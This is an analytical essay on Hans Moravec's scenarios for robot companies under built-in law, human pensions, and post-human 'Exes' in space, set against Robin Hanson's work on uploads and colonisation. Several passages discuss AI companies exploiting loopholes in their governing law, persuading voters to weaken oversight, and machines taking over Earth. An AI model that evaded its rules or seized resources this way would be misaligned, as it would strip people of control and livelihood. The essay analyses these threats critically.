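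Companies built this way would be "happy to die to ensure their legality". Moravec pointed to worker castes among social insects and to self-sacrificing mothers as natural examples of minds that enjoy serving. He expected few qualms about keeping machines far superior to humans in what he called "disenfranchised bondage".

He conceded that such companies might find creative interpretations of the law, and that people would need time to tune it to secure its intended meaning. This concession is larger than he made it sound, because simple modules judge the plans that immensely powerful modules invent. A company will therefore consider many more plans than any legislator can foresee, and some will satisfy the law's wording but defeat its purpose. Tuning helps only when people notice that something has gone wrong, and a company whose business is pleasing people might well keep them pleased with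 a bad outcome.

Accidents, unintended interactions and human malice could also produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence. Moravec proposed guarding against this with police clauses in the core law of every company. These would require lawful companies to act together against an outlaw, first by refusing to deal with it and then, if necessary, by force. He thought voters might extend the same clauses to threats from space. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make an overgrown company split into competitors. Other clauses would restrict the powers that companies could sell to people, so that nobody with a grudge could buy a superhuman weapon, and anyone who wanted to become more than human would have to leave Earth.

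The police clauses, which require companies to combine against a target, conflict with the antitrust clauses, which forbid them to combine. Some further rule has to distinguish a lawful posse from a cartel that claims to be one. The scheme also assumes that companies go wrong one at a time. A thousand lawful companies could probably contain one that malfunctions, but if they all run on the same core law and that law has a loophole, they may all find it at about the same time. Splitting large companies wouldn't help, since each half would inherit the loophole.

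Platt raised part of this problem in 1995, when he asked whether robot companies would look for loopholes in their instructions as businesses do now. Moravec replied by talking about malfunctions, police provisions and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first set, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the corporate laws, and that this would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

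By his own timetable, though, the best minds after about 2040 would be machines. Humans would therefore have to get the laws right before then, or ask the companies to help draft the rules that restrain them. The pension is supposed to support the whole species indefinitely, but it would need constant expert attention, which retired humans seem poorly placed to provide.

### The Gulf states and Switzerland

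Moravec didn't think people would find idleness hard. He wrote that retirement communities were a poor guide because most residents are old and in declining health. His main examples were countries, but he also cited the contented heirs of rich families and hunter-gatherers, who in a good location could get several days' food from an afternoon of fishing or picking berries. He called the future version "paradise with plumbing".

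Moravec compared the foreign workers paid with oil money in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to total automation. He wrote that citizens there receive free health care and education, and either undemanding government jobs or outright welfare. Most seemed to him happy to live their lives, and the only danger he saw was from poorer neighbours. He put their life expectancy and literacy among the world's highest. The literacy claim was too generous in 1993, when many Saudi adults still couldn't read. Case repeated the comparison in his review of *Robot* with no sign of disagreement.

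The Gulf states are reasonable evidence that a population can live on income it doesn't earn without falling apart, but much weaker evidence for Moravec's safeguards. In his scheme, people use their votes to keep the money coming, but in 1993 neither Saudi Arabia nor the Emirates held national elections. Moravec himself attributed their rulers' sharing of oil money to a tribal tradition. Kuwait did have an elected parliament, and when the emir suspended it in 2024, Kuwaitis lost their say over the budget but kept their benefits.

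Robot companies could also move abroad to escape heavy taxes, whereas oil stays in the ground. Foreign workers in the Gulf are no cleverer than the citizens, and the state can send them home, but Moravec's robots would also be the lawyers, engineers and policy makers. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out, but if the whole human race lived on rents, there would be no outside power to call on.

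Switzerland is a stranger choice because, as Moravec acknowledged, most Swiss people work. He used the country to show that prosperity and generous welfare, helped by Italian immigrant labour, can keep a population with several languages and religions at peace and still capable of achievement. The example offers some evidence about wealth and good institutions but very little about life without jobs.

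He thought it "only common sense" for people to vote themselves an income from taxes on labour-free industry. In June 2016, about 77 percent of Swiss voters rejected an unconditional basic income. Swiss industry was nowhere near labour-free, so the vote doesn't refute him, but it suggests that people with jobs will be slow to vote for such an income. If they wait until the jobs have gone, they will have to negotiate with companies that no longer need their labour.

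### Low taxes and persuasive companies

Moravec expected robot companies to operate globally while small communities, which he called tribes, set most of the taxes. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive companies away and lose the revenue. He compared this to overburdening a hunting ground, and expected such a tribe to learn "modesty of expectation". Poorer countries would catch up by offering these companies land and raw materials at a lower tax.

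How modest people would have to become depends on how much the robots produce. In the example above, pensioners need goods worth 90 coins to replace what wages used to buy. If output stays at 100 coins, that takes a tax of 90 percent, which almost any rival community could undercut. If robots raise output tenfold at the same prices, the same pension takes only 9 percent. Moravec was counting on something like the second case. Tax competition is less of a threat there, but it could still push the rate below 9 percent, because each community gains by undercutting its neighbours even if they all end up worse off.

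He accepted that the market wouldn't solve this by itself. He told Blair that the scheme needed "a little bit of human collusion" through something like the United Nations or the World Bank. International rules would make a robot company pay taxes to the people of whatever country it settled in. Governments have since tried a mild form of this. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, but the United States later negotiated an exemption for its own multinationals. Such an agreement can lose much of its value if a single large country stays out.

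The subtle steering of customers is harder to fix, because those customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes and revise their built-in law. A company that can model human psychology well enough to sell someone a holiday can also change that person's mind about corporate tax. Moravec described the companies as "just doing their job", so he apparently didn't regard steering as an offence that the law should prevent. Such a law would be hard to write anyway, because companies earn the money for their taxes by persuading customers.

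### The hollowed-out middle

Case also disagreed with Moravec about who would lose work first. Moravec pictured the world's workforce as a triangle, with low-paid jobs along the broad base and elite jobs at the tip. Robots would enter at the bottom and push people up into ever more skilled work, until the last people left the workforce from the top. Case replied that computers and machine tools were already driving a wedge into the middle of the triangle by taking over the work of middle managers and skilled production workers. Above the wedge were jobs too sensitive or complex for machines, and below it were jobs not worth building a machine to do.

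Case didn't think this would save anyone. He expected people to leave the labor market at both the top and the bottom as machines improved, and the vast majority of workers to become unemployable at any wage well within Moravec's forty years. He disagreed with Moravec about how this would happen, but not about the outcome, and he thought Moravec's insight into where employment was heading made the book worth reading by itself.

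But the order in which robots displace workers matters, because voters would have to support the pension. If robots displaced the whole base of the triangle first, a large and obviously jobless majority would demand support. Losing jobs in the middle leaves fewer people with no work at all and more in worse jobs, and they may not see themselves as future pensioners. Lowering the retirement age also helps the oldest workers first. If employers economised by hiring fewer beginners, the people who needed the pension most would be the last to qualify.

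Case was also less hopeful about poor countries. Cheap labour is the only comparative advantage many of them have, and he expected lights-out factories to destroy what was left of it and move production close to the richest customers. Moravec expected low taxes to attract the factories instead. Either could happen, but if Case is right, the countries that lose the most wages would also have the fewest companies to tax.

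### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the most serious modern objection to the welfare path. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, whom they have to keep at least somewhat content. People can also exert control by voting and choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that much of this control depends on institutions needing them. If AI takes over the work, institutions can drift away from human interests without a rebellion or sudden seizure of power. Losing influence in one area would also weaken people's influence in the others, because companies that gain economic power can use it to shape politics and culture.

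Moravec's scheme keeps the votes and the consumer choice but removes the need for human work. The example shows how little would then support those votes and choices. In the last row of the table, the companies sell goods for the same 100 coins they have just paid out in taxes and dividends. A single company still needs customers, because it will fail if they all go to a rival. But if the tax and the customers disappeared at the same time, the companies as a group would lose nothing and would save the cost of making the goods.

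Moravec would presumably answer that built-in law makes up for the companies' lack of need for people. Companies would support people because they wanted to, much as parents support a child who earns nothing. Existing pensioners also show that people can stop working and still benefit from political decisions. These are fair replies, and the Gulf states lend them some support, since their citizens have lived comfortably for decades under governments that hardly need their labour. But the rulers there are human, and today's pensioners have working children and live among voters who expect to grow old. Once everyone has retired, their support depends almost entirely on the built-in law. The objection therefore shows that the economic part of the plan can't make the companies keep their bargain, though not that the welfare path must fail. It also shows that Moravec was right to call the drafting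 of the companies' laws the most important thing humanity would ever do.

The share of US income that goes to employees as pay and benefits peaked around 1970 and has since fallen slowly to roughly half. It was already declining when Freeman wrote, so AI can't be the whole explanation. With workers still receiving about half of all income, the US is a long way from Moravec's scenario of warehouses full of unsold goods.

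Plans to share the proceeds have tended to follow Albus more than Moravec. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that large companies give shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year to a fund that would pay every American adult. The United States has enacted a smaller plan. Under a 2025 law, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 percent a year, that would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

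## The expansion path, competition among machine minds in space

Moravec's welfare path leads to the expansion path even if every robot company obeys the law. Voters tax the companies to pay for pensions, and Moravec expected high taxes on large, dangerous facilities on Earth. But the companies need ever bigger research projects to keep jaded customers interested. They can expand their research and avoid the taxes on such facilities by moving it into space.

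He thought the move would be cheap because sunlight and vacuum suit machinery, though they kill living tissue. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would use local material and energy to grow into a facility of almost any size. The facility could handle dangerous organisms far from anyone they might harm. It would send new product designs home and receive market news in return.

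This arrangement lasts only as long as the parent company. In an excerpt from Platt's interview in Elon University's predictions database, Moravec imagines a company that goes out of business and leaves its research division running unsupervised in space. He calls the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The division still has its built-in law, but the law rarely applies to the situations it meets, and it keeps redesigning itself with no voters to direct the changes.

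On the welfare path, companies that fail to please people go bankrupt, which keeps service good but means that even a well-run system would keep producing orphaned divisions. Voters could require a division to shut down or pass to a competitor when its parent fails. Moravec gave his companies police and antitrust clauses but didn't discuss such a rule. The rule would have to work every time, since a single division that escaped it could grow very large.

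### The renunciation clause

Moravec thought people would leave too, and that some would want to replace their bodies and brains with something much more powerful. This worried him because built-in law binds only companies, and a person who became an extensible robot could do enormous damage, deliberately or by accident. A ban would lead people to convert in secret, with "very ugly confrontations" when they were discovered.

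Moravec's compromise allows people on Earth to improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wants more has to renounce legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they get a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom, with no further help or interference from home. Moravec thought voters might let people hedge by keeping one copy of themselves on Earth, adjusted to prefer staying, while a bolder copy emigrates. He repeated the whole proposal almost word for word in 1994.

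He coined the word *Ex* for both kinds of emigrant, former humans and former companies. According to *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025), *Mind Children* had already described AIs and uploaded people together in space, subject to mostly Darwinian processes. The 1993 essay added a legal border around Earth and reasons for crossing it.

The clause protects Earth by sending its most ambitious residents into space, where they can become more dangerous. In *We, robots?*, a newspaper review of Moravec's later book *Robot*, Dewdney (1999) worried at first that Moravec, a libertarian in *Mind Children*, had turned authoritarian. He then decided that all the regulations were ways to get superintelligences off the Earth, so that they could compete and absorb each other freely.

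### Life among the Exes

Exes pay no taxes, and that alone could let them outgrow Earth's companies. Suppose an untaxed company reinvests its whole surplus and doubles in size every year, while an equally capable one loses half its surplus to taxes and grows by 50 percent. After ten years, the first is about 1,000 times its original size and the second about 58 times.

Moravec thought an entity that fell behind its neighbours would probably become their food. The neighbours would reorganise its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts to serve their own goals. People who waited too long on "slow Earth" could routinely meet the same fate, so the severance offer loses value each year they delay. A few might escape, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Others might negotiate the terms of their absorption before leaving.

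Moravec expected most encounters to be gentler than this. Some Exes would hold territory near a planet, close to the Sun or out among the comets, and others would head for nearby stars. They would trade inventions, skills and even entire personalities over a communications network. Small ones would join large ones, and large ones would divide or found colonies. Parasites would live off the rest, in hardware and in software, and many would start out as components of the larger beings they fed on. He compared the scene to pond water under a microscope, except that the creatures could be as big as planets.

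He told Platt that war would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces", according to the quotation preserved by Elon University. This gives two equally strong Exes a good reason not to fight when a third is nearby. It offers little protection to a weak Ex, which a strong neighbour could absorb quickly and with hardly any waste.

Moravec led a workshop on these ideas at the 1993 NASA symposium, and the notes printed with his paper record a good deal of doubt. People asked whether practically immortal minds would still feel any urge to compete. Such minds might become addicted to artificial pleasures, or merge into a collective so large that it slowed down like a bureaucracy.

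Selection could drive expansion even if not every Ex had an urge to grow, so the objection about urges isn't fatal. If 99 Exes out of 100 lose interest in growing, the hundredth can take the unclaimed matter, and before long it and its offshoots own most of what exists. But this fails if the contented Exes claimed the matter first and can defend it. The point about bureaucracy suggests a limit to mergers, which would help Moravec explain why there should be an ecology of Exes and not a single enormous one.

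### Constitutions

Moravec expected Exes to rebuild themselves more than they reproduced. An animal species can't suddenly adopt an iron skeleton, but an Ex could change its material and keep its design. Engineers did the same when they switched from stone to iron bridges but kept the arch, and when they replaced the vacuum tubes in radios with transistors but kept the circuit design.

Exes would still be subject to natural selection. No mind can reliably predict the behaviour of things more complex than itself, and prototypes reveal only the problems that appear quickly. Exes that made big mistakes, or too many small ones, would die.

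The results of selection can accumulate only if successful traits last, but Exes constantly redesign themselves. Moravec's solution was to divide an Ex's mind into a detailed design, which changes often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which hardly ever does. He compared the two parts to a nation's laws and its constitution, a person's general knowledge and deepest beliefs, and the soul and the spirit in some religions.

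An Ex deliberately does not question its constitution. Moravec called constitutions "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world". Traits such as aggressiveness, generosity or wanderlust have long-term consequences that simulations reveal only imperfectly, so it is safer to keep whatever has worked. Occasionally a constitution changes slightly, by accident, after much study, or because one Ex adopts part of another's. The effective versions spread and the worst die out.

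They resemble built-in law, except that no outsider writes or enforces them. Moravec thought former companies would keep much of corporate law in theirs, although a few paragraphs earlier he had said their built-in laws would matter less and less. Both could be true if Exes keep the rules useful among themselves, such as those on contracts and property, and drop the ones that served human voters.

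### The reputation argument

Moravec expected former humans to remain decent, and asked why anyone would choose to become a psychopath. His better argument was that among immortals "reputation is a ponderous force". People can maintain personal relationships with about two hundred others, but Exes would have memories like those of credit bureaus and could keep track of billions indefinitely. Trustworthy Exes would therefore find it much easier than cheats to enter profitable exchanges and joint ventures.

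Self-interest favours honesty only when dealings are repeated. Suppose an honest deal is worth 1 unit and cheating on it is worth 5, after which nobody deals with the cheat again. If the chance of a further deal is always *q*, an honest Ex can expect 1/(1 − *q*) units in total. Honesty is the better choice when this total is more than 5, so *q* has to be above 0.8. Immortals in a settled neighbourhood could easily meet that condition. But if cheating is worth 1,000 units, *q* has to be above 0.999, and even an immortal might be tempted to cheat.

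Remembering offences helps only if somebody notices them. *The Senses Have no Future* (Moravec, 1997) described robots that add "subtle slants" to gifts of useful information to subvert their neighbours, who might never find out.

News would also travel slowly for such fast minds. Moravec imagined minds that live through a subjective year in one second. Light takes about 500 seconds to reach the Earth from the Sun, so a warning about a cheat sent over that distance would seem to them to take about 500 years.

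The most doubtful assumption in Moravec's argument is that Exes have roughly equal power. If one Ex can absorb another, it gets everything the other owns and leaves no victim to complain. The rest would punish it only if they counted this as cheating, and Moravec had already described absorption as routine for slow Exes. Exes could deal honestly with their equals and still absorb slower ones. His argument therefore gives some reason to expect strong Exes to treat one another decently, but very little reason to expect them to treat a late arrival from Earth that way.

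### From new territory to finer computation

As a civilisation in space grows, its frontier becomes a smaller share of its territory. If the settled region is a sphere and the frontier is its outermost light year, the frontier takes up 27 percent of the volume at a radius of 10 light years and 3 percent at 100. Moravec starts from this point in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. Most Exes will have neighbours on every side and can grow only by making better use of the matter they already have. He told Blair that Exes in the interior would be like white-collar workers and those at the edge like frontiersmen.

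In the interior, Exes compete by thinking, so matter is more useful to them for computing than for limbs. They convert their bodies into computing elements, then shrink these to fit in more and make them faster. Eventually all activity is meaningful computation, and the inhabited part of the universe becomes what Moravec called a cyberspace.

In this scenario, the machine minds have to earn their memory and computing time. Some convert raw matter or invent better ways to compute. Others broker deals, run banks or make art that a few customers like. Those that don't earn enough shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures.

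Moravec changed his mind about whether robots would stay at the edge of the expansion. In a 1995 passage, also archived by Elon University, he described a sphere of cyberspace inside an expanding shell of robots, "glowing warmly" and with hardly anything visible on a human scale. Two years later he expected cyberspace to become so effective that a faster wave of conversion would overtake the robots at the physical frontier, leaving a single bubble of mind growing at nearly the speed of light.

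### How many cities fit in a solar system

Moravec also calculated how much room this would create, using only "conventional" physics.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the solar system | 10⁵⁶ | Astronomy, rounded low |
| Atoms needed to store one bit | 100 | Guess about future technology |
| Bits available | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵⁶ ÷ 100 |
| Bits to encode a human brain | 10¹⁵ | Rough estimate |
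| Bits for a person with body and surroundings | 10¹⁸ | Guess of a thousand times the brain |
| Bits for a city of a million | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ × 10⁶ |
| Cities in the solar system | 10³⁰ | 10⁵⁴ ÷ 10²⁴ |

That is a hundred million cities for every star in the visible universe. Moravec then multiplied the number by 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies, and got 10⁵¹ cities for the visible universe. The correct product is 10⁵², so his figure is ten times too small.

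The calculation is a single division:

cities = atoms ÷ (atoms per bit × bits per person × people per city)

A tenfold error in any input therefore changes the answer tenfold. The solar system has closer to 10⁵⁷ atoms, but nearly all of them are in the Sun. If the Exes leave the Sun alone, they can use roughly 10⁵⁴ atoms from the planets, enough for 10²⁸ cities. The asteroid belt alone has enough for about 10²¹ cities.

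Case reports that Moravec, in *Robot*, allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. That comes to 8 × 10¹⁴ bits, just under the figure in the table. If a synapse needs a thousand bytes, and the rest of the calculation scales with it, the number of cities falls to about 10²⁷. Moravec gave no derivation for the thousandfold allowance for bodies and surroundings, which may be too generous for a city, where people share the same streets.

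Storage density is the least constrained input. In 1997 Moravec wrote that people already took pride in storing one bit per atom, which would give 10³² cities. He then applied a limit calculated by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, under which the most information a sphere can hold is proportional to its mass times its radius. Moravec put this limit at 10⁸⁶ bits for the solar system, or 10⁶² cities. Nobody knows how to build storage that comes close to it.

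Reasonable-looking choices give anything from 10²¹ to 10⁶² cities, so the figure of 10³⁰ is very uncertain. But a much smaller gain would be enough to support the argument for turning inward. An Ex that goes from 100 atoms per bit to one has a hundred times the memory without travelling, while only about ten star systems lie within ten light years of the Sun.

The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to run the stored cities. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's entire output is enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. At Moravec's 1993 figure of ten trillion operations a second per brain, a city of a million brains needs 10¹⁹ operations a second. Even if each operation erased only one bit, sunlight could run only about 10²⁸ cities at full speed, about 1% of his total. Colder computers, or ones that avoid erasing bits, could run more.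 But Exes that had used up the Sun's atoms for memory would need another source of power.

### What *Robot* changed

*Robot* reuses much of the essay's section on space with small changes. In the mailing-list post *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, Fehlinger (2001) copied out the passages on Exes after another member doubted that Moravec had described them lying in wait for newcomers. In the essay, a few former humans escape, but Moravec doesn't explain how. In the book, they can spend their severance pay on fast starships and leave quickly in an unexpected direction, "morsels too tiny to be worth pursuit". The essay also compares people who arrange their own absorption to Faust soliciting bids for his soul, and the book adds that the bids come from "competing devils".

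The book also covers some of the engineering. The essay mentioned "surprisingly economical" ways of moving material to and from Earth but never described them. *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT* lists several pages of the book on skyhooks, long orbiting cables that could raise or lower cargo. The pages just before those cover bush robots, which Moravec called the "ultimate in physical bodies" in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 5*. According to The Futurist, the robot's stem would be a metre long and would branch 25 times, ending in a trillion fingers. Each finger would measure a thousand atoms and could make about a million movements a second. Branching 25 times produces roughly a trillion fingers if every branch splits into three.

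Other additions concern how far Exes could refine matter. Case reports that the best circuits of the time switched 100 billion times a second, and that switching more than a thousand times faster would break chemical bonds. To get past this limit, Moravec proposed "Higgsinium", a material in which hypothetical particles called Higgsinos replace electrons. It would be a trillion times as dense as normal matter and support circuits a million times as fast. No experiment has found a Higgsino, so the proposal is much more speculative than the city calculation, which needs only ordinary atoms.

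The book's largest change is to join two stories that Moravec told in separate essays in the early 1990s, one about the ecology of Exes and the other about the conversion of matter into cyberspace. In the book, the ecology he described in 1993 becomes a passing stage, followed by the conversion. Moravec, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, summarised the result as a colonising wave of robots that disappears in a wake of "increasingly pure thinking stuff". Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, a review in *Analog*, read it the same way, with superminds surpassing the Exes and then giving way to an intelligent universe.

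Company owners also fare worse in *Robot* than in the 1993 scenario, where they kept their dividends unless they sold out. Dewdney reports that in the book capitalism ends within a century, because companies that waste resources on paying their owners lose to competitors that don't. The same pressure would act on companies that pay the taxes funding the pension. In his preview Moravec wrote that "tame" superintelligences could support people "for a while", but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. Fehlinger quotes a blunter version from a part of the book called "Coddling Earth", where Moravec wrote that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever".

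## Could a protected Earth last, and what would competition select for?

Moravec's two paths have to share one solar system, with retired humans on Earth and the Exes, who live outside human law, in space. The case that this can't last has four premises:

1. Some minds escape human law.
2. They grow faster than anything that stays under it.
3. They come to want the matter of the Earth.
4. Earth's defence fails.

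Under Moravec's plan, ambitious people are paid to leave Earth, and research divisions keep running in space after their companies go bankrupt. He also expected the space frontier to develop faster than "Earth's tame economy".

The third is less obvious, because the Earth has only about one part in 450 of the mass of the planets. If Exes doubled in size every year until they had used up all the other planets, adding the Earth would keep them growing for about one more day. But the Earth also has about half the rock and metal of the inner planets, and when everything else has an owner, a single interested Ex is enough.

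In 1993 Moravec answered the fourth premise in one sentence, suggesting that voters might widen the police clauses in corporate law to support "a planetary defense". But the defenders would be taxed companies, and the attackers would pay no tax. In the earlier example, an untaxed company doubles every year and a taxed one grows by half, so if the two sides start at the same size, the attackers are 18 times as large after ten years. At these rates, even if one defender could hold off a thousand attackers of its own size, that advantage would last only 24 years. Growth has to stop when the matter runs out, so a defence that survived until then might hold permanently.

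By 1995 Moravec expected machines to take over the Earth. He told Platt that competing machines would soon convert all the local material in space and use all the available sunlight, and would eventually find the planet tempting. The takeover would be "swift and painless" because humans would understand too little to know what had happened. As consolation, he said the machines would take an interest in their own origins, as people do, and could use few resources to re-create human civilisation down to the atom.

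The notes from Moravec's NASA workshop in 1993 describe humanity giving up the planet in a deal with the machines. The machines get all the Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and in exchange they provide an "improved" synthetic environment for human minds to live in. A planetary defence would not help, because nobody would have to fight.

### Property rights as a defence

The economist Robin Hanson thought that machines might leave human property alone out of self-interest. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would stop uploads from refusing to repay their loans and seizing everything else. He compared this to asking why short people don't kill all the tall people. They probably could, but they don't know where the killing would end, since blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. In a footnote, he extended the argument to AIs capable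 of wanting to revolt.

*The case for AI property rights* makes the same point about AIs that hold property under the same law as people. An AI that helped expropriate humans would weaken the rules that protect its own property. The essay attributes respect for property more to the logic of coordination than to innate human values, so AIs could respect human property without liking humans.

They wouldn't have to give up much either. Suppose humans own 1 percent of an economy that then grows a millionfold. Even if they keep only a ten-thousandth of that share, their holdings will be worth as much as the whole original economy. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings today could keep many of our descendants alive if property rights are secure in the future.

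Hanson's advice is therefore nearly the opposite of Moravec's. Moravec wanted to keep robot companies in bondage and send anyone who outgrew humanity into space. Hanson thought it might be especially unwise to treat uploads as property or slaves, and that banishing them "into space, the seas, or the attic" could be a mistake. He wanted uploads to live among ordinary people, work with them, and borrow from the same banks. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart. The Exes would live apart by law, so Hanson's argument gives much less reason to expect safety for Moravec's Earth than for a mixed society.

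It also fails if the machines can agree on where to draw the line. In 1823 the US Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans could not sell their land to private buyers, and this did not make settlers' titles against one another any less secure. A rule that protects only those who think above a certain speed might be just as stable. If one Ex absorbed all the others, it would need no property law.

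Humans could lose the Earth legally. If machines wrote the law, they might tax idle land heavily or impose compulsory purchase. Hanson concedes that richer neighbours could outbid our descendants for scarce things like sea views, and an Ex may see the whole planet as prime land. Humanity could end up without a habitat even if every owner sold at an excellent price.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue for AI property rights. They write that under present law, humans and AIs are likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable or destroy the other whatever the other does, even though the conflict badly harms both. They propose giving AIs the private-law rights that companies have, including the rights to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides have something to gain from peace. But trade gives a strong party a reason to keep a weak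 one alive only while the weak one has something to offer. Moravec's robot companies can already make contracts and hold property, yet retired humans have little to sell them, and the Exes don't even need human customers.

### What an uploaded human would have to give up

If humans accepted the machines' offer and moved into cyberspace, they would have to pay for memory and computing time. Moravec argued in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that they could stay solvent only by becoming less and less human.

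An uploaded person needs a simulated body and surroundings, because a mind deprived of its senses soon hallucinates. Other programs appear to this person as animals or demons, and data as books or treasure chests. Running the simulation costs money, and by Moravec's figures a person with a body and surroundings takes up a thousand times as much memory as the brain alone. AIs built for cyberspace don't have this expense, and Moravec compared the human among them to someone in a deep diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins.

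The obvious way to save memory is to drop the body simulation and the parts of the mind that interpret its signals, and have simpler programs supply only the details the person would notice. By Moravec's figures, this could save up to 99.9 percent of the memory, but the person still thinks like a human and still loses business to AIs. The person then starts buying replacements for inner mental processes from the AIs, one at a time, until none of the original ways of thinking is left. Moravec admired the resulting mind but wrote that it "could in no sense be considered any longer human", which leaves open whether it is still the same person.

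This argument is more convincing than a story about conquest because each step is a sensible purchase. But it applies only to people who have to work for a living. An upload with enough investments could keep its body, its garden and its slow habits indefinitely, because it wouldn't need to compete for work. Moravec allowed for a few humans who would earn a living from human-flavoured art, but he didn't discuss savings. His conclusion therefore depends on whether human property is secure, as does the survival of the Earth.

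### Copies and the price of labour

Hanson reached a different result by assuming that nobody understands the brain well enough to separate it into working parts. In his 1994 scenario, engineers can copy a brain neuron by neuron before they can write a program of equal intelligence. Uploads can't get better mental parts because none exist, but they can copy themselves, and each copy can start work immediately.

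His example was a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if the copy's wages will pay for a life worth living after repayments on the loan that bought its brain and body. Suppose clients spend 100,000 coins a year on contracts, shared among 1,000 human lawyers. Then three lawyers, Ana, Ben and Carla, upload. Ana's copies will work for 40 coins a year, Ben's for 20 and Carla's for 10, including 5 coins in loan repayments for each copy.

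| Who is making copies | Lowest wage accepted | Lawyers at work | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ana | 40 | 2,500 | 40 |
| Ben | 20 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Carla | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |

Ana's copies leave the profession when Ben's arrive, and Ben's leave when Carla's do. In the end all 10,000 lawyers are copies of Carla. She only has to be competent and willing to live on less than anyone else, even if Ana or Ben is a better lawyer.

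Hanson thought nearly everyone could still end up better off. Lenders collect 50,000 coins a year from Carla's copies, and clients get ten times as much legal work for their money. A human lawyer who owned enough shares in the lenders could stop working and grow richer. One who had put everything into a law degree would lose it all, so in 1994 Hanson advised readers to diversify. He also suggested taxing uploads to compensate those who lost out, but conceded in a footnote that this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

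Investors would speed up the selection by looking for people like Carla. Hanson expected most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short. They would see the end of a short-lived copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. The desire for children would fade, because a child is a worse investment than an adult copy. But he didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because selection would favour the family of copies with the best long-term return. Rest and comfort would therefore survive as far as they paid for themselves.

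Hanson expanded the essay into a book about such a society, *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em" is short for emulation, his later word for an upload. Most ems descend from fewer than a thousand humans, they typically think about a thousand times as fast as people do, and their economy doubles every month or so. They work most of their waking hours for wages near subsistence. Yet they needn't feel hungry or ill, because Hanson expected pleasant simulated surroundings to cost little compared with running the brain, whereas Moravec had treated the surroundings as the larger expense. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *Book Review* (2016), says he usually dismisses Hanson's research as impossible at first, then thinks about it for years.

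By 2026 AI was far ahead of uploading, so Hanson's scenario, in which uploads come first, now looks unlikely. His argument about wages doesn't depend on that order, because a company can copy a competent AI program more easily than a lawyer. But his reassurance that the workers would still be recognisably human does depend on uploads coming first. He wrote that the upload era would end once people could design human-level intelligence cheaply or modify brains substantially, and declined to project much beyond that.

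### Colonists who spend everything on speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied the same reasoning to interstellar travel. His colonists send out "seeds", small craft that can start a new colony at another star. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever gets there first keeps it.

The speed of a line of colonies depends on how long each one waits before launching as well as on how fast its seeds fly:

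average speed = distance ÷ (waiting time + distance ÷ flight speed)

Suppose the stars are 10 light years apart and seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. If each colony spends 80 years building up its new home before sending out the next seeds, the colonies spread 10 light years every 100 years. If each spends only 20 years, they spread the same distance every 40 years. After a million years the faster colonizers are 250,000 light years out and the slower ones 100,000, and almost every star the slower ones reach is already taken.

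A colony can't launch its seeds too early, because it must first be able to build enough for one to survive on average. If 999 in 1,000 die on the way, it must launch 1,000. Hanson showed that competition pushes the leading colonies to this limit. If they could produce more survivors, some could give up the extra seeds to spread faster, and their descendants would become the new leaders. Sturdier seeds also greatly reduce the number needed. If the risk of destruction is constant along the way, a million seeds that travel twice as far on average before being destroyed are as effective as a trillion plain ones.

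The colonists at the front therefore spend everything they have on colonising. Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, and his answer differs sharply from Moravec's picture of space filling up with thought. Few colonists stay far behind the frontier, and those who do hurry to catch up. The wave can leave behind large quiet regions with unused resources, and even lone living worlds like ours. A planet passed over in this way is safer than one surrounded by Exes with nowhere else to grow.

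A legal limit on speed would change the outcome but would be hard to enforce. Hanson wrote in a March 1998 mailing-list post that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the wave rise roughly exponentially with their lead. The police would have to outrun settlers already travelling at the highest sustainable speed.

Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives evolution plenty of time to act, while long-range settlement would involve few generations and might lead to different strategies. Crossing ten billion light years takes a billion generations in hops of 10 light years, but only ten generations in hops of a billion light years.

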